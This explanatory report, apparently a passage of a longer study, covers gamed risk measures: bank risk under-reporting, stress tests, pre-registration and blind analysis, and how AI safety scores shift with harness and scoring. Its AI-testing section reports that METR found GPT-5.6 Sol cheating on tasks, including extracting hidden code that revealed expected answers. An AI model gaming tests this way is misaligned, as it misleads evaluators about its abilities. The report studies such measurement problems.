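Banks also hold shares, bonds and currencies for trading, and report the risk of these holdings as a daily value at risk. If a bank reports $10 million at the usual 99% level, it expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. A bank with risky holdings should report a higher figure than a cautious bank, but both should have exceptions on about one day in 100. Regulators can therefore check the figure within months by counting exceptions.

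*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly reports from large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. With 63 trading days in a quarter, a bank that measured its risk accurately would average 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks' overall average was close to this, at 0.54, but they averaged 0.09 before 2007, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 afterwards.

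A bank had more exceptions in the quarters after its own capital fell, even after accounting for changes that affected every bank, such as market turmoil. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower (a typical amount of variation in the sample), it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, an increase about twice the overall average number per quarter.

The banks that lost capital in the crisis may have had bad models, which would produce the same pattern without any tuning. Begley and colleagues tested this using a threshold in the rules. A bank with up to four exceptions in the past year is in the green zone, where its capital requirement for trading is three times its value at risk over ten days. At the fifth exception it enters the yellow zone, where it faces closer scrutiny and a higher multiple, which reaches four at ten exceptions. A bank with four exceptions therefore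 has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five already faces much of the penalty and has less to lose by under-reporting its risk.

Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. A model is unlikely to become that much worse between the fourth exception and the fifth. But the average bank had only about two exceptions a year, so relatively few cases can have been close to the threshold.

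Begley and colleagues also found that a bank's reported risk responded less to recent market volatility when the bank had little capital, which suggests that banks adjusted the volatility figures in their models. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova examined banks' methods, including the type of simulation, the holding period and how many years of past prices they used. For example, if the past year was calm, a bank that used only that year's prices would report less risk than one that included an earlier crash, and a bank could defend either choice. Banks with little capital tended to choose the less conservative methods. In a separate paper, Sizova also found under-reporting in a larger data set than Begley and colleagues used.

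### Risk weights across 21 countries

*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) uses the annual accounts of 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After a bank received approval to use its own models, its risk-weighted assets fell by about €2.90 for every €100 of total assets. For the average bank, this was equivalent to raising its capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points without adding capital.

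The average fall is weak evidence of tuning. A bank might have switched to safer loans, measured its risks better or built a faulty model in good faith. The Basel Committee had also calibrated the formula so that banks that adopted it would need less capital, as a reward for building the models.

Risk weights fell further at banks with little capital, in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers, and where supervisors oversaw many banks that used their own models. Mariathasan and Merrouche also found that, among banks that failed, reported risk rose before the failure at those using the standard rules. It did not rise at those using their own models, and it fell at the ones with little capital.

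But annual accounts do not show individual loans, so the researchers could not compare two banks' estimates for the same borrower. They could control for broad categories of lending, but a bank may still have moved to safer borrowers within a category.

### Taking parameters out of the bank's hands

Regulators can limit tuning by supplying some of the numbers themselves, as the Dutch government did for chemical plants. Banking rules do this to different degrees.

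| Arrangement | What the bank supplies | What the regulator supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced internal ratings | All three estimates | The formula and, in newer rules, minimum values |
| Foundation internal ratings | Probability of default | The formula, loss given default and exposure at default |
| Standard rules | Facts about the loan | The risk weight, in some cases based on an outside credit rating |
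| Federal Reserve stress test | Data on its loans and income | The scenario and the models that estimate losses |

Behn and colleagues compared the foundation and advanced internal-ratings approaches in Germany. Loans under the advanced approach had lower risk weights in every year except 2009, but higher losses in every year. This is the most direct evidence in the banking studies for having a third party set parameters, because the gap between reported risk and actual losses was larger where the bank supplied more of the numbers. However, the banks had chosen their approach, so those that chose the advanced one may have differed in other ways. The foundation approach also did not eliminate the problem, since banks still set the probability of default.

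By the mid-2010s the Basel Committee was also concerned about banks' models. VoxEU, a website where economists summarise research, reports that average risk weights at Europe's 50 largest banking groups fell significantly between 2008 and 2014, while credit risk rose in most countries. In March 2016 the Committee proposed barring banks from using their own models for some loans, such as those to financial institutions.

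The final rules, from December 2017, were milder. For loans to large companies and other banks, a bank may still estimate the probability of default but must take the loss given default from the regulator. For other company loans, it may still use its own estimate of the loss given default, but the estimate must be at least 25% if the loan is unsecured. This minimum prevents extremely low values but leaves a lot of room above it. In the earlier example, the bank could still lower its loss given default from 35% to 25%, which would cut the risk weight from 90% to about 64%.

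The 2017 rules also require a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard rules would give, whatever its own models produce. If the standard figure is €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must hold capital against €72.5 billion, and it gains nothing by tuning its models down to €50 billion. A bank whose models give €90 billion can still gain by tuning them down to €72.5 billion.

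Countries have been slow to apply this floor. The European Union's schedule, adopted in 2024, starts at 50% in 2025, rises to 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% only in 2030. At the 2026 level, the bank with €60 billion would not yet need more capital. In January 2025, Britain's regulator postponed its version of the rules until January 2027.

### What fixed parameters miss

Banks could get around fixed risk weights long before they had their own models. Under the 1988 rules, loans to sound and struggling companies both had a weight of 100%. Suppose a bank lends €10 million to each kind of company and, after funding costs and expected losses, earns €100,000 a year on the safe loan and €250,000 on the risky one. Each loan requires €800,000 of capital, so the bank earns 12.5% on that capital from the safe loan and 31% from the risky one. A bank that wants the higher return can shift its lending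 toward risky companies while reporting every number honestly.

Finer categories reduce this problem but do not remove it. Santos and a co-author (2018) studied rules that base capital on credit ratings. Loans with the same rating can differ in systematic risk, the tendency to lose value when the whole economy does badly. Loans with more systematic risk pay higher interest, but the rules require the same capital for them. The study found that banks with less capital chose syndicated loans with more systematic risk and higher interest. These loans are likely to go bad at the same time, when the bank is least able to absorb the losses.

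Banks' own models can also contain useful information, even if some banks tune them. In an earlier version of their paper, Mariathasan and Merrouche tested which measure of capital best predicted bank failures in the 2007–2010 crisis. For banks under the second Basel agreement, capital relative to risk-weighted assets was the better predictor when the risk of a crisis was low. When that risk was high, capital relative to unweighted total assets was more reliable. These results support using both measures.

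The 72.5% floor lets the bank use its own model but limits how far the model can reduce its capital requirement. Once the floor applies, the requirement depends on the standard weights, so the bank again has a reason to choose loans whose standard weight is too low for their risk. To limit this, the regulator has to keep checking the standard weights against losses.

### The dispute over publishing the stress-test models

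The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets part of large banks' capital requirements with an annual stress test. It invents a severe recession and uses its own models to estimate how much each bank would lose. A bank cannot tune these models, but if it knows how they work, it can choose loans whose losses they underestimate.

Suppose the Federal Reserve's stress test model predicts a 4% loss on one kind of property loan in a severe recession, when the true figure would be 8%. If the model is public, a bank could buy $10 billion of these loans, and the test would count $400 million of losses instead of $800 million. Other banks could do the same, so one error in the model would become a weakness in the whole banking system. Keeping the model secret makes the error harder to exploit, though banks can learn something about the model from their results each year.

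Secrecy also has drawbacks, because banks cannot point out errors they cannot see and find it harder to plan how much capital they will need. Zhao (2023) examines how much of its method a regulator should disclose, assuming that the bank knows more about its own assets and the regulator knows more about economic conditions. Disclosure then lets the bank correct the regulator about those assets, but it also helps the bank exploit the regulator's weaker knowledge of them.

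In 2026 the Federal Reserve moved towards disclosure. In February it kept banks' existing stress-test requirements in place until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on its models (Federal Reserve, 2026). Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said this would allow it to correct any deficiencies. It still tested 32 banks in 2026, using a hypothetical scenario in which unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by 30%. In June it reported that all 32 stayed above their minimum capital, but the results did not change any bank's requirement.

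The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 on 30 September 2026 to make the changes final, Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Federal Reserve must now invite public comment every year on its scenarios and on any material changes to its models, according to *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*, a Brazilian news report from TNOnline. It has also decided which models it will use in 2027. From 2028 it will average each bank's two most recent results. It expects this to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing the total.

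Settling the models before the test also prevents the Federal Reserve from changing them after it sees a bank's result. But the banks will know the rules while they can still rearrange their loans. For banks with large trading operations, the new rules counter this by testing them against two different market shocks each year and counting whichever causes the larger loss. A bank that arranges its holdings to do well in one shock may do badly in the other.

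Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, said they would significantly weaken the test and could leave the financial system relying on a test that lacks credibility. The annual comments may add to this problem, because banks, like Dutch chemical companies, have little reason to point out errors that favour them.

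## Pre-registration in clinical trials and psychology

The Federal Reserve now fixes its models before it tests any bank, and researchers who pre-register make a similar commitment for a single study. Researchers in medicine and psychology have pre-registered studies for long enough for others to measure whether results change and whether researchers follow their plans.

### From the plan to the report

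Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks. Before they enrol any patients, they describe the trial in a public registry, which dates the entry. They name heart attacks within five years as the primary outcome, the one result by which they will judge the drug. They also list several secondary outcomes, such as strokes, blood pressure and deaths from any cause, and state how many patients they will recruit and how they will analyse the data.

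After the trial, the researchers report the primary outcome, whatever the result, and then all the secondary ones. If they changed the plan during the trial, perhaps because many patients dropped out early, they record the change in a deviation log.

Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If they measure many outcomes and pick the main one afterwards, they will often find a significant benefit from a useless drug. Naming a primary outcome in advance prevents this problem, which Kasy and Spiess quantified for a choice among ten results.

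Registrations vary widely in how much they fix. A bare registration is little more than a public notice of a planned study and its main outcomes. Researchers can still decide later whom to exclude and which statistical model to use. A detailed analysis plan fixes those choices too, by setting out each hypothesis, the calculation that will test it and the rules for cleaning the data.

For a registered report, the journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data and, if it accepts the plan, also commits to publishing the paper whatever the results. Authors can then make only minor changes to the method, with the editor's approval. The journal's commitment addresses publication bias, since journals tend to favour significant results and many studies without them stay unpublished. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according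 to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, before publication, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards were registered, and 2 (8%) found a benefit.

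Unpublished failures could have inflated the earlier success rate, but not by enough to explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin found ten trials without a published result. If all ten had been failures from before 2000, that rate would still have been 43%.

The later trials also provide some evidence that registration made a difference. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to present those as their main findings, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have claimed success, about the same as before 2000.

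But all the registered trials in this sample were published after all the unregistered ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had started most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a switch to tougher comparisons, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). They do not claim that registration caused the fall.

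Another problem is that Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, even if the trial had already begun. In their list, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, two of them in 1991. Many of the researchers therefore probably registered while their trials were under way. Registering then would still have constrained them if they had not yet seen the results.

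*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Other comparisons of registered and unregistered trials conflict. In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) cite one that found no difference in outcomes and others that found larger effects in unregistered trials. One of the latter examined trials in Cochrane reviews (systematic summaries of medical evidence).

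### Registered reports and registries in psychology

In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

The 96% is hard to believe even without the comparison. Researchers often aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If every study had met that target and every hypothesis had been true, only about 80% of the papers would have found support.

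It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the format. Researchers may choose a registered report when they are testing a risky idea or repeating a doubtful experiment. The two samples also came from different sources. An earlier conference version, *Positive result rates in psychology*, describes finding ordinary papers by searching for phrases such as "test the hypothesis" and taking registered reports from a curated list. Because a registered report combines a reviewed plan with a promise to publish, the comparison cannot separate the effect of less tuning from that of less publication bias.

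*Preregistration in practice* summarises similar comparisons by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues. Both comparisons mixed registered reports with other pre-registered studies. *Preregistration in practice* instead compared ordinary papers with studies that researchers had only entered in a registry, where they normally police themselves.

Wiseman and Watt studied a stricter registry for parapsychology, the study of claimed psychic abilities. The Koestler Parapsychology Unit at Edinburgh University has run it since 2012. Its administrators review every plan to test a hypothesis and have asked for revisions to almost all. Once testing begins, researchers cannot alter or withdraw the plan. Wiseman and Watt also describe how the *European Journal of Parapsychology* ran a forerunner of registered reports from 1976 to 1992.

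| Comparison | Type of pre-registration | Positive results, pre-registered | Positive results, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Mixed | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | Mixed | 48% | 66% |
| *Preregistration in practice* | Registry without review | About 68% | About 68% |
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Wiseman and Watt | Registry with review | 16% | 47% |
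| *European Journal of Parapsychology* | Early registered reports | 8% | 28% |

Only the comparison that used unreviewed registrations alone has no gap. Wiseman and Watt suggest that registries reduce tuning only if they involve substantial scrutiny and transparency. The comparisons are consistent with this, but they cover different fields and count results in different ways, so review may not be the reason for the difference.

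Parapsychology is a useful test of pre-registration because most scientists think there is nothing to find. If they are right, tests at the usual threshold should support very few hypotheses, and even 16% is too many. Pre-registration cannot correct an experiment in which participants pick up ordinary clues to the answer. Publication bias may also remain, since 15 of the registry's 53 hypothesis-testing studies had posted no results. The researchers who chose to register may have been more careful or more sceptical than those who did not. Watt also co-founded the registry, so she had an interest in finding that it worked.

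### Detailed plans in economics

The best evidence on how much detail a plan needs comes from economics. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2022) examined 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. It looked for signs of tuning by comparing the number of results just above and just below the threshold for significance. If researchers report whatever they find, about as many results should fall just below the threshold as just above it. A surplus just above it suggests that some researchers adjusted their analysis until the result crossed the threshold.

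Registration by itself made almost no difference to the share of significant results near the threshold. The share was 1.8 percentage points lower in registered studies, a gap that chance could easily produce. Among registered studies, it was about 10 points lower in those with a full analysis plan than in those without one. The studies with a plan also showed less publication bias. Brodeur and colleagues estimate that a significant result was 1.38 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one if the study had a plan, and 2.09 times as likely if it did not.

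People who write a full plan may also be more careful in other ways, which the researchers could not measure, although they adjusted for the journal and the authors' background. They counted any entry made before the trial ended as registration, and only 29 articles had one from before the trial began, which may partly explain why registration alone had so little effect. They counted a plan as complete if an article's authors had attached a document, without grading its contents. Ofosu and Posner read 195 plans from 2011 to 2016 and concluded that the plans were not comprehensive enough to serve their purpose.

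Brodeur and colleagues' published 2024 version keeps both conclusions. It also cites an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys, who found no change near the threshold after medical journals began to require registration. That counts against a strong effect of registration alone in medicine too, despite the fall in positive heart trials.

None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to register or not. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* (Dudda, Kormann and colleagues, 2025) searched six databases for studies that tested ways of making research more reliable, and calls the evidence "remarkably limited in many respects". The search ended in August 2023, so it missed later studies.

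### Switched outcomes

A good plan has no effect if the researchers depart from it and nobody notices. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared all 67 trial reports published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 with each trial's earlier protocol or registry entry. All five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that let researchers change outcomes if they declare the change and give a reason.

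The team found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials. The trial researchers had correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They had also added outcomes, declaring only about 14% of them and leaving 365 undeclared.

These figures measure how often reports depart from plans, not how often researchers switched outcomes to get a better result. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge motives, and some omissions may have been due to carelessness or lack of space. They cite an earlier review of 27 similar studies, in which the typical study found primary outcome discrepancies in 31% of trials. Eight of those studies also checked whether the switch had favoured significant results, and found that it had in half the trials.

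The Oxford team wrote a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed most of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days. Some editors defended the discrepancies. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect the main results.

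Checking a trial took between one and seven hours, which is very little work compared with running a large trial. It was also reliable, since the team later learned of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies it had recorded. But the team could not make anyone correct a paper. A regulator that required a plan for an AI risk assessment would need to pay someone to compare the report with the plan, and would need to decide in advance what happens when the two differ.

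Requiring registration is not enough either. The American Economic Association's journals began requiring it for field experiments in January 2018. Brodeur and colleagues found that only 35% of the test results in those journals came from pre-registered articles, though some of the papers may have been submitted before the rule took effect.

### A retracted paper about good practice

In 2023 Protzko and colleagues reported that 86% of their attempts to replicate newly discovered findings had succeeded. According to *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), they credited practices that included large samples and pre-registration. An 86% success rate would be remarkable, since researchers in a much larger project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, replicated 151 of 274 published claims (55%).

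Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer compared the project's files with the paper. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they report that the authors had not pre-registered the replicability analyses, although the paper stated that they had. The original plan was instead to test whether effects fade as scientists keep studying them.

The journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024. The retraction notice lists the missing pre-registration and the "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data", as quoted in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024), a blog post by a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the investigation. Jessica looked for the plans of the project's pilot studies, which the paper also described as registered, and found only a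 handful.

The authors included the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes pre-registration, so ignorance of the rules is an unlikely explanation. The notice does not establish that anyone meant to mislead. The problem came to light because the project's files were public and two critics read them. The journal's reviewers had asked for more detail about the pilot studies, but the journal published the paper anyway. Jessica agrees with a commenter that journals retract papers too rarely for retraction to work as a general means of enforcement, and that this paper received far more scrutiny than most.

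### One data set, several answers

A plan commits researchers to one analysis, but another competent team might have planned a different one. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), published in *Nature* in April, tested this using one claim from each of 100 published studies. At least five analysts per claim received the original data and the same question, and each chose their own method. According to the news service idw, 457 analysts carried out 504 analyses.

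Only 34% of the new analyses gave the same result as the original to within a twentieth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much the people in the data vary). With a margin four times as wide, 57% did. The conclusions were more stable. The analyst reached the original conclusion in 74% of the analyses, found no effect or could not tell in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%.

As in the inspection round robin, these differences measure analysts' freedom rather than tuning, but a company could exploit them by shopping for a favorable expert. If every claim had the same 26% chance of failing a new analysis, a company that commissioned five analyses of an unwelcome claim would have a 78% chance of getting at least one that did not support it. The real chance is probably lower, because the failures are likely to cluster on the weaker claims.

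Pre-registration would stop an analyst from choosing a method because of the result it gives. But even if all 504 analysts had registered their plans, their answers would still have differed, and someone reading only one of the registered studies would not see that variation.

### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists use blind analysis as another way to keep a result from influencing the method. They work on the real data but hide the final answer from themselves until they have finished the analysis.

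Suppose a team is measuring a quantity with a predicted value of 100. A computer adds a secret number, say 7.3, to every result the team sees. The analysts get 109.1. They can still look for faults in the equipment and check whether two halves of the data agree, because the same number was added to both. But when they correct a fault and the figure falls to 108.6, they cannot tell whether the actual result has moved towards 100 or away from it. Once they agree the method is final, they reveal the secret number, subtract it, and publish the answer, 101.3, whatever they think of it.

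The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab used a version of this to measure the magnetism of the muon, a subatomic particle. Two people outside the collaboration set the experiment's clock to a secret frequency and disclosed it only after the analysts had agreed to publish. In searches for new particles, physicists often hide the part of the data where the particle would appear and use the rest to set their rules for selecting data.

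Nobody can foresee every fault when writing a plan, but blinding lets a physicist who finds a broken sensor halfway through change the method without knowing which way the change will push the result. It also stops people from searching for errors only in unwelcome results. Blinding depends on someone else keeping the secret, and it works less well when the analysts can guess the answer from other evidence, as an AI developer's staff often could.

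### Plans and discovery

Some researchers object that plans hinder discovery, because the most interesting finding may be one nobody expected. Brodeur and colleagues point out that plans also take time to write, which is harder for junior researchers with few assistants. A trial in an unstable setting may lose participants or run into other problems that make its plan impossible to follow.

Like Vaccaro, supporters reply that researchers can still explore if they label the work as exploratory. Registered reports can include analyses researchers thought of after seeing the data. In the parapsychology registry, 45 of the 98 studies are exploratory, and the administrators ask for much less detail about them. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends that researchers who have no hypothesis to test still register how they will process the data.

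Some evidence suggests that plans leave room for originality. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They judged the registered reports much more rigorous and no less novel or creative. The study measured opinions of finished papers, so it could not detect ideas that researchers dropped for not fitting a plan.

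Labelling work as exploratory may also count against it. Devezer and colleagues, whom a critic quotes in *The Torture of Straw Men*, dispute the claim that exploratory projects imply poor statistical practice. If editors or managers believe that claim, researchers have a reason to hide their exploration, which would defeat the purpose of the label.

Labelling unexpected findings has the drawback that a real one may take years to confirm. Some of the 12 registered heart trials with a benefit on another outcome may have found something that would help patients. Their researchers were free to report it, but confirming it would take a new trial with that outcome as the primary one. In Kaplan and Irvin's later group, a trial took between 3 and 14 years from its first funding to publication.

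## Experiments on how AI test results change with the method chosen

The analysts in the *Nature* study started with the same data and still disagreed. People who test AI models have more freedom, because they also decide how to produce the data. They choose the harness, the format of the questions, the scoring rule and the number of trials. Several recent experiments measured how much these choices change the results. They show how far a developer could shift a result by choosing the method to suit it, though none shows that anyone has done so.

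Some of the differences come from choices that a shared rule could settle, such as whether a model sees a list of possible answers. Others come from uncertainty about what the model can do, and would remain even if everyone followed the same rules.

### Six models in four harnesses

For *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras of Harvard University gave the same questions to six models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Each model answered in four ways:

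- Direct: the model receives the question and answers it.
- ReAct: the model works in up to five steps and can use simple tools, such as a calculator.
- Multi-agent: a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the answers.

Before collecting data, Gringras registered a plan that set out the hypotheses, scoring rules, main statistical model and rules for excluding data. It also listed 29 choices that another analyst could have made differently. A program scored 81% of the answers by checking each multiple-choice answer against the correct one. An AI model judged the rest after software removed text that could identify the tested model or the harness.

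The study still departed from its plan. Gringras added a sixth model and replaced the main statistical method, and also mistakenly limited answers in the three more complex harnesses to half the planned length. The original sycophancy questions turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so Gringras introduced new ones in an addendum to the plan. Gringras also discarded 2,000 answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. A developer could easily miss such an error if it did not record which version produced each answer.

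Across the remaining 60,112 answers, the models gave a safe or correct answer 75.9% of the time when they answered directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent harness. With map-reduce, the figure fell to 68.6%.

Much of that fall seems to come from the test itself. Most of the questions were multiple choice, but map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question into parts. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions and retested five models. Four recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing.

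The effect also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer that could choose the harness after testing could therefore make both models look better by picking direct answers for Opus 4.6 and map-reduce for Llama 4.

The statistical choices also mattered, at least for small effects. In the main analysis, the multi-agent harness made the models slightly less safe. Gringras ran 384 alternative analyses that varied nine choices, and in 74% of them the same harness made the models significantly safer. By contrast, the fall in safety with map-reduce was significant in all 18 versions of the main analysis.

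### Question format and scoring

In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same questions with and without a list of answers to choose from. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers.

| Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

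The question format even changed which model came first. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on the multiple-choice sycophancy questions (57% to 42%), but Opus 4.6 scored higher on the open-ended ones (75% to 60%). These comparisons mix the effects of question format and scoring method, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones. There were also only 70 sycophancy questions.

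The scoring method could change the conclusions even when the answers stayed the same. Some researchers detect refusals by searching for keywords. According to Gringras, that method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings. In another part of the study, a faulty text search produced a false gap of 48 percentage points. Gringras discovered the error only by reading the answers alongside their scores.

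A convention could fix the format and the judge, but it would not show which format best predicts how a model treats its users. Gringras recommends testing each configuration separately and warns against basing a release decision on one combined safety score.

The study covered everyday safety properties, not dangerous capabilities, which may be more or less sensitive to the method. Opus 4.6 was one of the models tested and also helped build the testing software. Without its results, the fall with map-reduce was 5.6 points instead of 7.3.

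Gringras's remark that pre-registration is almost absent from AI safety testing is not based on a count. But Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, also report that AI research venues do not require it. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, held workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few papers compared with the main conference.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

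A harness can matter far more in a test of ability. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

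| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of effort changed the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the other, where the lowest score was 34 points above the highest Standard score.

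According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares companies' models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with its maker's own tools. The Provider Adapter result is usually more relevant for dangerous abilities, because someone misusing the model may have those tools too. A convention could specify which harness to use for each purpose. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

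The figures are easy to misuse without the labels. OpenAI cited the 99.9% when it launched the model. Many people then compared it with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although that score came from the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison.

OpenAI had already investigated the 7.8%, which its staff found puzzlingly low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and discarded the oldest messages when the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

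OpenAI had a good reason to make the change, since its products use the same settings. But its staff looked for a problem because the score was disappointing. In a test for a dangerous ability, a low score would be good news, so a developer would have less reason to look for the same fault.

### A time horizon of 11 hours or more than 270

Even with one model and one harness, the result can depend on what counts as a success. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. This is different from how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

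In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task prohibits. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

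| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a long horizon. The highest figure is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR instead judged from the long-term trend in AI and other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

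If a model took a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly, counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability. If the shortcut exists only in the test, counting the attempt as a success overstates what the model could do in real work. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so changing the harness could change the result even if the scoring rule stays the same.

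METR's standard rule determines which of the three figures to report, but it cannot narrow the wide interval around 11.3 hours or show how the model would have done without cheating. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would provide better evidence.

The measurement was also not fully independent, because OpenAI had to approve the report and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on its confidential information. METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

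### How much a clean result can show

Many safety tests aim for zero harmful answers, but the number of trials limits what that result can show. Suppose a team sends a model 300 harmful prompts and gets no harmful answers. If the model gave harmful answers to 1% of such prompts, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The team can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate of harmful answers to such prompts is below about 1%.

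For a harm rate *p* and *n* independent trials, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this equal to 5%:

**(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n***

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 30 clean trials, the harm rate could still be as high as about 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean trials. In a product with many users, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 harmful answers to a million similar requests.

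The formula assumes independent trials. If the team sent 30 different prompts ten times each, and the model always gave the same response to a given prompt, the 300 trials would contain only as much information as 30. The upper limit would then be about 10% instead of 1%. A convention could require developers to report the number of different prompts as well as the total number of trials.

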